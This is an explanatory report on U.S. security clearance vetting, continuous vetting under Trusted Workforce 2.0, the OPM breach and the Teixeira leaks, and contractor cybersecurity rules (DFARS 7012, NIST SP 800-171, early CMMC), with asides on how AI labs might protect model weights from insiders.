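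He was arrested twice more while in the Navy, once after firing a gun, but his command did not record either arrest in the clearance system because his regular duties did not involve classified information. His employer therefore saw a clean record when it hired him in 2012. In August 2013, his behavior worried the company enough that it temporarily suspended his access, but it did not report him. His next reinvestigation was not due until about 2017.

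The Department of Defense review cautioned that neither vetting nor building security was designed to prevent this kind of violence, but it recommended continuous checks on everyone the Pentagon had cleared and a central office to combine reports that looked harmless on their own. It also noted that 31 percent of OPM's investigations had been judged inadequate or incomplete. At a Department of Defense (2014) briefing, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said the Pentagon would consider taking investigations back from OPM, which had taken over most of them in 2005.

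### The theft of the files

In 2015, OPM discovered that hackers had stolen the vetting system's records. They took background-investigation data on 21.5 million people and the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, according to FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). They also stole 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

The data were valuable to a foreign intelligence service because an SF-86 lists a person's debts, past troubles and relatives abroad. Adjudicators use these details to judge whether someone might be vulnerable to recruitment, and a foreign service could use them to decide whom to recruit and how.

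OPM's inspector general had warned for years of weaknesses, including the lack of strong multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a Republican staff report, concluded that OPM could have prevented the theft. It urged agencies to adopt "zero trust" security, which does not trust users just because they are already inside the network. In October 2016, a new National Background Investigations Bureau (NBIB) took over investigations, but it was still part of OPM.

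Any organization that vets people this thoroughly must also protect the personal information it collects. An AI lab that copied the SF-86 for its own staff would have to secure their answers as well as its model weights.

### The backlog

The new bureau inherited a growing backlog of investigations. OPM had stopped using its largest investigation contractor, USIS, in 2014 after allegations about the company's quality reviews. USIS and its parent later agreed to a $30 million settlement, with no finding of liability. USIS had also carried out Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017) reports that the number of pending investigations rose from 190,000 in August 2014 to more than 709,000 in September 2017. The share of agencies GAO reviewed that met their time targets for initial Top Secret clearances fell from 59 percent in fiscal year 2012 to 10 percent by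 2016.

The backlog peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018, then fell to about 567,000 by January 2019. OPM's *NBIB Significantly Reduces Background Investigation Inventory* (2019) attributes the drop to automation, reorganized work and policy changes. The Pentagon took over the bureau's work in October 2019 through the newly formed DCSA, which later reported that the backlog had fallen to 188,000 cases, a level it could handle on time.

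On October 1, 2018, NBIB's backlog included 178,500 periodic reinvestigations and 288,827 initial clearance investigations, so nearly two in five of these cases concerned people who already had clearances. Five years between Top Secret reinvestigations had already been too long to catch Snowden, but the government had extended the interval to six years because of the backlog, according to ClearanceJobs' *2018 State of the Security Clearance Process* (2018).

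## Continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0, 2018 to 2026

In March 2018, with the backlog of investigations near its peak, the government began an overhaul of personnel vetting called Trusted Workforce 2.0. The Performance Accountability Council, led by senior officials from the White House budget office, ODNI, OPM and the Pentagon, runs it. The overhaul's main change was to replace reinvestigations every few years with automated checks of cleared people's records throughout their service.

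The Performance Accountability Council dealt with the backlog first. According to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), the time for a Top Secret clearance fell from 411 days to 141 by early 2021, and for a Secret clearance from 173 days to 74. Officials then spent until 2024 writing new rules and moving cleared staff into continuous vetting. Agencies are now putting the rest of the rules into practice. The council originally planned to finish by September 2026 but now plans to finish by September 2028.

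### What the reform changed

ClearanceJobs' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Gets Visionary with New Vetting Doctrine* (2021) summarizes the reform as "one-three-five", which stands for one vetting model, three investigation tiers and five scenarios.

Under the single model, all agencies follow the same guidelines and standards, whether they are vetting an intelligence analyst or a clerk who needs no clearance. The three tiers are the low, moderate and high ones that replaced the earlier five. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) describes the five scenarios:

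1. Initial vetting covers people who are new to government work.
2. Continuous vetting covers people who have already passed and remain in their jobs.
3. An upgrade is for someone who moves to a more sensitive job in the same organization.
4. A transfer of trust is for someone who moves to another agency.
5. Re-establishment of trust is for someone who returns after a break in service.

The last three should save a lot of repeated work. If an engineer with a Secret clearance moves to another agency's contract, the new agency should accept the existing decision instead of starting again. In mid-2026, DCSA took about two days to authorize a transfer within the Pentagon. It is unclear how well this works across the government, because GAO found in January 2024 that ODNI lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances.

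In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to conduct the new investigations, and other agencies have until September 2027. A new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire will eventually replace the SF-86 and two other forms, but applicants and employees submitted only just over 300 of the new questionnaires between April and June 2026.

### From a record to a decision

Suppose the radar company's engineer, who had $40,000 of debt and parents in Shanghai, gets her Secret clearance. The government then enrolls her in continuous vetting, using details such as her name, Social Security number, addresses and passport information. The Federal Register's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024), a notice from ODNI, lists what its system checks these details against:

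- government databases on crime, terrorism, finances, foreign travel and clearance status
- commercial collections of public records, including civil, criminal and tax records
- credit reports
- earlier background investigations, and periodic surveys of the employee and their supervisors.

Some checks run at set times, while for others the data provider sends an alert when new information appears. The FBI's Rap Back service, for example, can report a new arrest of someone whose fingerprints it holds.

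DCSA's computers compare each result with a threshold and generate an alert if the result meets it. A DCSA analyst must then validate the alert. According to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a guide on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, the analyst confirms that the record belongs to the right person, that it meets the threshold, and that the government has not already considered the information.

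If the alert passes, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator decides whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the person's eligibility (DCSA, 2022). The agency may also work with the person to fix the problem, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*.

If the engineer stopped following her repayment plan and a new debt went to a collection agency, her credit report could trigger an alert. The analyst would check that the debt was hers and that the adjudicator didn't already know about it. An investigator might then ask her what had happened. If her husband had lost his job again and she had already called her creditors, she would probably keep her clearance. Under the old system, the government might not have found out for up to ten years unless someone reported it.

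On July 31, 2021, DCSA received an early alert about a warrant for a clearance holder on charges including attempted murder, over an incident the day before. Staff validated the alert and passed it to the person's security manager and the police, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reports that the police made an arrest, and that the alert came five and a half years before the person's next scheduled reinvestigation.

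### Continuous evaluation and network monitoring

Continuous vetting grew out of an earlier program called continuous evaluation. ODNI set the policy for that program on January 12, 2018, two months after GAO criticized the program for having no formal policy or plan. Continuous evaluation ran automated record checks between periodic reinvestigations. The Commerce Department's *Continuous Evaluation* says that the program supplemented the existing process. Continuous vetting keeps the automated checks, adds information from the person's own agency and further investigation where needed, and ends periodic reinvestigations.

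Neither program's record checks show what a person does on a classified network. *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide, lists suspicious financial activity and credit among the alert categories in continuous vetting. Someone who copies a thousand secret files at work but pays their bills on time will not trigger either alert. Seeing what people do on the network requires user activity monitoring, in which software records actions such as searches, downloads and printing.

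An AI lab could monitor activity on its own computers without a government sponsor, and this would be a more direct way to catch an employee copying model weights than record checks.

### What the checks have found

The Pentagon had enrolled all 3.6 million of its clearance holders in continuous vetting by October 2021, and the rest of the national security workforce was enrolled by the end of 2022, according to Federal News Network's *New vetting guidelines set to advance security clearance reform ideas*. Agencies have been slower to enroll people who hold "nonsensitive public trust" jobs, where abuse of the position could damage public trust in the government but would not affect national security. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts enrollment in mid-2026 at 54 percent of that group and 78 percent of everyone the program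 is meant to cover. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026.

The Pentagon reports that it now learns of potentially adverse information an average of three years earlier for people with Top Secret clearances and seven years earlier for people with Secret clearances. The first figure is about what one would expect, since a problem that arises at a random point in a five- or six-year cycle goes unchecked for two and a half to three years on average. By the same reasoning, the average for a ten-year cycle should be five years, so seven is surprisingly high. Late reinvestigations might explain some of the difference. The gain is large either way, but it only shows that the government learns of debts and arrests sooner, not that it catches more spies.

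The number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. In GAO's 2025 survey, at least 31 of 45 agencies said that continuous vetting or related record checks had helped them, for example by reducing risk or saving money. Contractors noticed less of a difference. GAO estimated that 22 percent of them thought the reform had improved their ability to manage risk when taking on new staff, while 45 percent saw no change.

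Someone then has to resolve each alert, which is a growing problem. DCSA had about 984,000 contractor employees enrolled in 2026, around a quarter of the total. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors complained at a meeting of the industry's advisory committee that year that they had no reliable timeline for open cases. An open case can stop an employee from moving to a new contract even while they keep working in their current trusted position. The delay wastes a cleared worker's time if the alert is trivial, and leaves the person with access to secrets if it is serious.

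Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that a representative of the contractor MANTECH asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' facility security officers, who usually know whether an employee still works for the company and how to reach them. DCSA said it would develop better figures.

Civilian agencies may also have trouble acting on warnings. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's report on the Department of Homeland Security. The department disputes the suggestion that these employees held national security positions for years without proper vetting. The council itself rated the reform's progress on managing risk "Poor" in mid-2026, the second-lowest of five grades, because of delays in improving continuous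 vetting.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He received a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI in June 2021, and by February 2022 he had started posting classified information on Discord. He first posted retyped text, then, from about January 2023, photographs of documents, including some that described an ongoing war and troop locations. The FBI arrested him on April 13, 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

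The Pentagon had enrolled all its clearance holders before the leaks began, so Teixeira should have been under continuous vetting throughout. But people in his unit saw far more than a record check could have. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence material that he didn't need for his job. His supervisor learned of it but wrote nothing down.
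- On September 15, a colleague saw him copying from intelligence reports onto a sticky note. Someone told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did. His supervisor told him to stop taking notes and recorded the incident in a memo.
- On October 25, he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with what appeared to be SCI. He received another order to stop, and the unit wrote another memo.
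- On January 30, 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence material again. Security officials then received a heavily watered-down account, without the memos.

Three people in Jack Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they had to report what they had seen and deliberately did not. Some feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a full report from any one of them could have shortened the leaks by several months. The supervisors did not know he was posting the material online, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"...*. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

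The background investigation had also turned up negative information about Teixeira. The adjudicators considered it and cleared him, which the guidelines allow, but his unit never received the details. The inspector general thought the unit might have reacted faster if it had known, and that Teixeira could have been a candidate for closer monitoring.

As in Edward Snowden's case, much of the failure was about access. Teixeira needed to log in to a Top Secret network to maintain it, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. Many people in the unit thought a clearance and a login gave them permission to look at anything they could find. The unit encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. On night shifts, Teixeira could spend hours alone in parts of the building, and nobody monitored what staff printed.

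The inspector general traced part of the confusion to the need-to-know rule. Under the 1995 executive order on clearances, the person who hands over information decides whether the recipient needs to know it. This works for a paper file in a safe, but on a searchable network readers can open files without asking anyone. An AI lab may face the same problem with the engineers who run its servers, since they may be able to reach model weights or research notes they have no reason to open.

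Continuous vetting can pick up this sort of warning because it can include an agency's own information and surveys of supervisors. But Teixeira's supervisors, who had already chosen to protect him, would still have had to report on him honestly.

### Processing times and the backlog, 2025 and 2026

Clearance processing slowed again after the early gains, then sped up. The fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025, 220 days that summer, and 148 days in early 2026. The 2026 figure is close to the 2021 level and still about twice the council's target of 75 days.

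Average processing times usually leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which makes the process look much faster than it is. The council began reporting on all cases in the spring of 2026, and DCSA has done the same for contractors. The table gives the average number of days for initial cases on each measure.

| Measure | Secret or moderate tier | Top Secret or high tier |
|---|---:|---:|
| DCSA investigation only, fastest 90 percent, April to June 2026 | 49 | 67 |
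| DCSA investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 | 82 |
| Whole process, all agencies, fastest 90 percent, January to March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Whole process, contractors only, all cases, mid-2026 | 197 | 243 |

For contractors, adjudication, the decision on whether to grant a clearance, now takes longer than the investigation. ClearanceJobs reports that a Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, with 20 for preparing the request, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. Hiring more investigators would therefore not shorten the longest stage.

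About 80 percent of those vetted can start work before a final decision, though only around half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. In the spring of 2026, preliminary decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-tier jobs and 24 for high-tier ones.

DCSA's backlog fell from 259,000 cases in the summer of 2024 to 162,000 a year later and 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 in the spring. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the spring figure at more than 152,000, and also gives shorter investigation times than the main report for the same quarter. The two may count different kinds of case. The Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY25-Q4 & FY26-Q1)* (2026) gives a target of about 80,000 cases by September 2026. On either count, the backlog was moving away from that target.

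Part of the increase came from continuous vetting. Pending investigations of alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The reform has therefore replaced one source of repeat investigations with another, although the new investigations are limited to people who triggered an alert.

DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. It may be hard to tell how much difference this makes. GAO reported in December 2025 that the government's data on clearance times were not reliable enough for ODNI to oversee the process, and in July 2026 it again urged ODNI to act on its recommendations (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

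### The computer system behind the reform

After hackers stole OPM's files in 2015, the Pentagon set out to replace the old computer systems with a new one, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). Most federal agencies and more than 13,000 companies and other industry organizations are meant to use it. The Pentagon began work in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019.

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee on February 24, 2026, reports that DCSA took over the project in October 2020 and promised the first full set of functions by September 2023. DCSA missed that date too, and in early 2024 it paused development to rethink the plan. It has given up on building everything from scratch and is now moving the data to the cloud and modernizing the old systems' code. DCSA expects to finish this work by September 2027 and retire the old equipment the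 following year.

The Pentagon spent $2.4 billion on vetting systems from 2017 to 2024, about $1.1 billion on developing NBIS and the rest on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. Some of the old systems are still on OPM's network, more than a decade after the theft. GAO made 13 recommendations in June 2024 about cybersecurity and privacy in NBIS and the older systems, and DCSA had dealt with 12 of them by May 2025.

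These delays have held back the rest of the reform. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. One agency spent months preparing for a new NBIS adjudication tool, then learned that DCSA would cancel it. Contractors said they typed the same information into two systems. The most complete version of continuous vetting also depends on NBIS, and the council does not expect to have that version for cleared staff until fiscal year 2028.

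GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA had not identified the project's critical path (the chain of tasks in which any delay pushes back the finish date) or analyzed the risks to the schedule as a whole. Program officials replied that a critical path would misrepresent how they work, because they develop the software in small steps and revise their plans as they go. That approach is common, but this program had been missing deadlines since 2019. At least 46 percent of the NBIS milestones in the reform's January 2026 plan had slipped since April 2025.

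At the February hearing, DCSA's acting director, Justin Overbaugh, called a detailed schedule "nonnegotiable" and promised one by March or April, according to MeriTalk's *DCSA Acting Director Pledges NBIS Schedule by Spring*. Nine days later, DCSA hired the consulting firm KPMG to write the schedule. DCSA asked for a critical path and a risk analysis, according to the contract notice on SAM Daily (2026).

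## NIST SP 800-171 and the years of self-reported compliance, 2013 to 2019

Clearances protect classified information, but a lot of useful information about American weapons is unclassified and stored on contractors' ordinary office networks. Chinese hackers have stolen designs for the F-35 fighter, the Patriot PAC-3 missile, the THAAD missile-defense system and the Littoral Combat Ship, according to The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, which cites earlier reports prepared for the Pentagon.

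The U.S. Department of Defense (2013) proposed security rules for contractors' unclassified networks in June 2011 and finalized them on November 18, 2013. The rules created the contract clause DFARS 7012, which at first covered only technical information with a military or space use. That version required contractors to meet security controls from NIST SP 800-53, according to Alston & Bird's *Department of Defense Publishes Safeguarding Rule Requiring Contractors to Follow NIST Security*. Contractors also had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and keep certain evidence for 90 days, according to Mondaq's *DoD Issues Final DFARS Rule Regarding Safeguarding Unclassified Controlled Technical Information*.

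NIST wrote SP 800-53 for federal agencies' own systems, and some of its controls make little sense for a private company. In June 2015, NIST published a shorter standard for contractors, SP 800-171. The Pentagon switched DFARS 7012 to the new standard that year, extended the clause to other kinds of CUI, and gave contractors until December 31, 2017, to comply.

Small businesses objected to the cost. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), which finalized the changes that October, records a warning that smaller suppliers could not afford the equipment and skilled staff. One commenter suggested a one-time subsidy. The Pentagon replied that the country would lose far more from stolen technology, and that information is no less valuable when a small company holds it. It promised training and outreach but did not offer funding.

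Other companies did not want to judge which information the clause covered. The Pentagon agreed to mark or otherwise identify the covered information it supplied, but contractors still had to recognize covered information they developed during the work.

### What the clause requires

Suppose the radar company from earlier sections also receives unclassified engineering drawings that are CUI and keeps them on its office network. Under the May 2024 text of DFARS 7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), the company must implement at least NIST SP 800-171 on that network. It can ask to skip a requirement or substitute another measure. The Pentagon's chief information officer then decides whether the requirement does not apply to the company or the substitute works equally well.

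If the company discovers an intrusion that affects the network or the drawings, it has 72 hours to report it to the Pentagon. The company must also:

- look for evidence that someone got at the CUI, and identify the computers, data and user accounts involved
- send any malicious software it isolates to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center
- keep copies of the affected systems and relevant network traffic for at least 90 days after the report, so that the Pentagon can ask for them
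- give the Pentagon access to further information or equipment if it needs them for a forensic analysis.

The 72-hour reporting period starts when a company discovers a break-in, so a company with poor monitoring may have nothing to report even if hackers get in often.

The company can store the drawings with an outside cloud provider if the provider's security is equivalent to the "Moderate" baseline of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. The provider must also follow the rules on reporting incidents and preserving evidence. An AI lab that rented a data center to train a model on CUI would have to ensure that the operator met these conditions.

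If the radar company sends some drawings to a machine shop, it must put DFARS 7012 in the shop's subcontract, even if the shop supplies a commercial product. The shop then has to meet NIST SP 800-171 too, report its own incidents to the Pentagon, and give the radar company the report number. The clause doesn't require the radar company to check the shop's network.

The 2016 rule clarified that a project properly scoped as fundamental research involves no covered information. It also limited coverage of export-controlled information to cases where the information is connected with a Pentagon contract, so an AI lab could hold export-controlled know-how that DFARS 7012 did not cover.

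DFARS 7012 had no provision for routine inspections. Bidders represented that they would implement the standard, and the government largely accepted this without checking.

### The 110 requirements

NIST SP 800-171, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Viscuso and colleagues, 2016), takes its requirements from two federal documents. Its broad "basic" requirements come from FIPS 200, which sets minimum security requirements for federal systems. Its more specific "derived" requirements come from the moderate baseline of NIST SP 800-53, a set of controls for systems where a breach could seriously harm an agency's operations, its assets or individuals.

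NIST SP 800-171 leaves out controls that were mainly the government's responsibility, had no direct connection to confidentiality, or were things NIST expected companies to do anyway. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't see it, while integrity means preventing unauthorized changes and availability means keeping information and systems usable. Because of these omissions, none of the 110 requirements obliges a company to make backups, though it must protect the confidentiality of any it has. An attacker who destroyed the only copy of a radar drawing would do serious damage that the standard was not mainly designed to prevent.

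The 110 requirements fall into 14 families:

| Family | Requirements | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Access control | 22 | Limit what each authorized user can do |
| Awareness and training | 3 | Teach staff to recognize signs of an insider threat |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Trace actions on the system to individual users |
| Configuration management | 9 | Keep an inventory of hardware and software |
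| Identification and authentication | 11 | Use multi-factor authentication |
| Incident response | 3 | Test the company's ability to handle an incident |
| Maintenance | 6 | Supervise repair staff who lack authorized access |
| Media protection | 9 | Wipe or destroy disks before disposal |
| Personnel security | 2 | Screen people before giving them access |
| Physical protection | 6 | Escort visitors |
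| Risk assessment | 3 | Scan for known vulnerabilities |
| Security assessment | 4 | Check whether the controls work |
| System and communications protection | 16 | Block network traffic unless there is a reason to allow it |
| System and information integrity | 7 | Correct system flaws promptly |

The access rules follow the principle of "least privilege", which means people get only the access their jobs require. An accountant at the radar company should not be able to open radar drawings. An administrator should use an ordinary account for everyday work and the administrator account only for tasks that need it. Everyone who logs in over the network needs multi-factor authentication, and administrators also need it when they log in directly at the machine.

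The company must keep logs detailed enough to investigate unauthorized activity, and must protect them from tampering. It has to synchronize its computers' clocks so that an investigator can match events on different machines. It must also review its logs and connect the findings from different records to find suspicious patterns.

A company has to encrypt CUI on laptops and phones, and also in transit unless it has a suitable physical safeguard. The encryption product must have passed government testing under a standard called FIPS 140, so a well-regarded algorithm in an untested product does not count. This rule generally applies to information outside the protected network, so the company doesn't necessarily have to encrypt drawings on a secure internal server.

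The company must control the use of removable media such as USB drives and ban any that have no identifiable owner. It must also mark media that contain CUI and keep track of them when they leave a controlled area.

Many requirements leave the details to the company. For example, it must set a minimum password complexity and lock idle screens, but the standard does not specify a password length or how many minutes a screen can be idle before it locks. The standard also requires personnel screening but leaves the details open and does not require a security clearance, so an engineer whom the government would refuse a clearance might still be able to work with CUI.

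### Newer versions

Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, published in February 2020, made only minor editorial changes and left the security requirements as they were (NIST, 2020). NIST (2024) replaced it with Revision 3, which has 97 requirements in 17 families. Revision 3 has fewer requirements than Revision 2 mostly because some were merged, not because security was weakened. The new families cover planning, the purchase of systems and services, and supply-chain risk. Revision 3 also leaves blanks in some requirements for an agency to fill in, such as how often a company must do something.

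DFARS 7012 would have applied Revision 3 to new contracts automatically, because the clause refers to the version in effect when the Pentagon invites bids. The Pentagon prevented this with a "class deviation", a temporary change to the clause. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation* explains that contractors must continue to follow Revision 2. They therefore work to a standard that NIST has replaced and whose requirements have barely changed since 2016.

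The 24 extra requirements that the Pentagon plans to impose through CMMC for critical programs and high-value assets come from a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172. It is designed to stop "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-funded attackers who may stay inside a network for a long time. Unlike NIST SP 800-171, it is also designed to protect integrity and availability, according to NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*. The February 2021 edition has 35 enhanced requirements in all, including two-person approval for critical operations and active searches for intruders who have evaded other defenses.

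*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced that edition in May 2026. NIST called it Revision 3 to match the numbering of NIST SP 800-171. It expands the requirements on access, network segmentation, equipment tracking and supply chains. Pillitteri and Ross don't expect agencies to impose every requirement, and let each agency choose based on its needs and risks.

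The law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had not yet adopted the new edition of the enhanced requirements for CMMC. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* still refers to Revision 2 of the main standard and the 2021 edition of the enhanced requirements.

### Plans and scores

A contractor has to describe its security in a system security plan. The plan states which systems it covers, where they operate, how they connect to others, and how the company meets each requirement. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020) prescribes no format or level of detail, so the plan can be long or short.

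The company writes a plan of action for each unmet requirement, explaining how and when it will meet it. This softened the 2017 deadline considerably, because a company could still seek contracts in 2018 even if it had only planned how to meet some requirements.

In 2019 the Pentagon tried out a common way to score companies' progress. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces the June 2020 version. Every company starts with 110 points and loses some for each unmet requirement:

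- It loses 5 points if the gap could let an attacker do serious damage to the network or steal a lot of CUI. There are 42 of these requirements.
- It loses 3 points if the effect would be specific and confined, as with 14 requirements.
- It loses 1 point if the effect would be limited or indirect, as with 51 requirements.

Two requirements allow partial credit. A company loses 5 points if it has no multi-factor authentication, but only 3 if it has introduced it for remote users and administrators. It loses 5 points if it has no encryption and 3 if its encryption product lacks government validation. The remaining requirement, the system security plan, has no point value because an assessor can't score a company without one.

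Suppose the radar company has the following gaps:

| Gap | Requirements missed | Points lost for each | Total lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious gaps, such as no audit logs or control over USB drives | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| Confined gaps, such as unencrypted CUI on laptops | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Limited gaps, such as unescorted visitors | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Multi-factor authentication only for remote users and administrators | 1 | 3 | 3 |
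| Encryption without government validation | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **All gaps** | **37** | | **123** |

The score is 110 − 123 = −13, even though the company meets 73 of the 110 requirements. A company that missed all 51 one-point requirements and no others would score 59. The lowest possible score is −203.

Plans of action earn no points. If the radar company has rolled out a control to three-quarters of its staff and plans to finish next month, the control generally still counts as missing. But if a problem arises after a company has put a control in place, such as a software patch that invalidates an encryption product's government approval, the company keeps its points as long as it is properly dealing with the problem. It can also keep them for a specialized machine that can't meet a requirement, if it explains the exception in its security plan. Temporary problems have no fixed deadline, which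 leaves companies some room to grade themselves generously.

The scoring method has three levels of assessment. In a "basic" assessment, the company scores itself, and the Pentagon officially rates its confidence in the result as "Low". Pentagon staff review the company's security plan for a "medium" assessment, and for a "high" one they also examine evidence that the controls exist and work.

From November 2020, companies needed a score in a Pentagon database from at least a basic assessment done within the past three years, according to DARPA's *CMMC 2.0 Tech Office Training* (2026). The scoring method sets no passing mark. For basic assessments, the database shows the total score and the date by which the company expects to reach 110, but not which requirements the company has missed. A contracting officer who saw a score of 105 could not tell from the database whether the company lacked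 five minor controls or had no multi-factor authentication at all.

### The theft of Navy submarine data

In January and February 2018, just after the deadline for meeting NIST SP 800-171, Chinese government hackers broke into the network of a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island and took 614 gigabytes of data. The Washington Post reports that the data included plans for Sea Dragon, a secretive project to put a supersonic anti-ship missile on submarines, along with sensor data, information about submarines' cryptographic systems, and an electronic warfare library. Investigators attributed the theft to China's Ministry of State Security.

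All of the material was on the contractor's unclassified network, but officials said it would count as classified once combined. A large collection of sensor readings could help China work out how far away an American submarine can detect a Chinese one, even though a single reading might reveal little.

Officials did not name the contractor or say whether it met the 110 requirements, so the theft does not prove that it had broken its promises. The problem may instead be that the collection should have been classified, in which case even meeting every requirement would have protected it less than it needed. The Navy was also responsible for noticing how much its contractor was accumulating.

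### The inspector general's audit

On June 8, 2018, the day The Washington Post published its story, the secretary of defense asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine how contractors protected CUI. The DoD Office of Inspector General published the resulting report, *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*, in July 2019.

The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contract involved no CUI, or the CUI stayed on government systems. They assessed the other nine and returned to one contractor from an earlier audit. They discuss only a security incident for one of these ten.

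They found weaknesses at every contractor. The main ones were:

| Weakness | Contractors |
|---|---:|
| Sessions stayed unlocked too long, or logon attempts had no proper limit | 8 |
| No enforcement of multi-factor authentication | 7 |
| No enforcement of strong passwords | 7 |
| Slow to deal with known vulnerabilities | 6 |
| Poor protection of CUI on removable media | 6 |
| No proper reports or reviews of system activity | 3 |
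| Users had more access than their duties required | 3 |
| Failure to identify vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Inadequate physical security | 2 |

The figure for multi-factor authentication may be too low, because the detailed findings describe gaps at nine contractors. Two had not used it at all on networks with CUI, and seven had not put it on every workstation. One of the two introduced it during the audit. The other's system administrator said it was a financial hardship for small businesses and he didn't think it was standard for them. An official at another company considered it unnecessary because the building had strong physical security. These companies had all accepted contracts that required multi-factor authentication, and they seem to have been open about the gaps, so the Pentagon could have found out by asking.

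The findings on passwords and screen locks are less clear. The auditors wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity or three failed logons. The Defense Department's chief information officer objected that federal CUI rules did not allow the department to require this. NIST SP 800-171 gives no such numbers, so some of these contractors could reasonably have believed they complied.

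The auditors did not draw a random sample that would support a statistical estimate, so the audit does not show that most contractors lacked multi-factor authentication. But the nine newly selected companies did substantial business with the Pentagon, holding 3,374 contracts with 18 of the 24 Pentagon contracting agencies in the sample.

The audit was just as critical of the Pentagon. Its contracting offices had no process for checking a company's network before awarding a contract, or for verifying later that the company had put the required controls in place. They did not consistently track which contractors held CUI, and had no proper process for marking it, despite the promise in the 2016 rule. The Pentagon therefore did not know how much of its information contractors had. In May 2018 it had put DCSA in charge of overseeing CUI at contractors, but DCSA had not begun by February 2019.

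Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Pentagon, including break-ins, stolen laptops and accidental disclosures. That is a small number for an industry with more than 12,000 companies holding large contracts, though contractors with poor monitoring may have missed other incidents. In 84 cases, contractors could not tell whether the incident had exposed private personal information.

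In one case, classified information ended up on a contractor's internal network, a commercial cloud service and a webmail server. Neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office responsible for the contract, dealt with it promptly, and the information stayed unprotected on the cloud service and the webmail server for almost two years.

The auditors recommended that contracting offices check companies' security before awarding contracts and at least once a year during the work. According to GAO, the Pentagon responded to the audit by creating CMMC in 2020.

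## The redesign of CMMC and the fraud cases of the waiting years, 2019 to 2025

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019, the same year its inspector general reported security weaknesses at every contractor assessed. Contractors had mostly vouched for their own compliance with NIST SP 800-171, and officials wanted independent checks before awarding contracts. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. But the final rules did not take effect until November 10, 2025. Until then, companies kept scoring themselves, and any company that lied about its score risked a fraud suit.

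### The five-level version

The Pentagon published the first version of CMMC as an interim rule in September 2020 and planned to phase it in over five years. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that replaced it, the first version had five levels and relied on private assessors. It added 20 security practices to those in the NIST standard, along with tests of "process maturity", meaning how well a company had made security part of its routine management. The NIST standard let a company promise to fix gaps later, but the first version of CMMC required it to meet every requirement by the time it won the contract.

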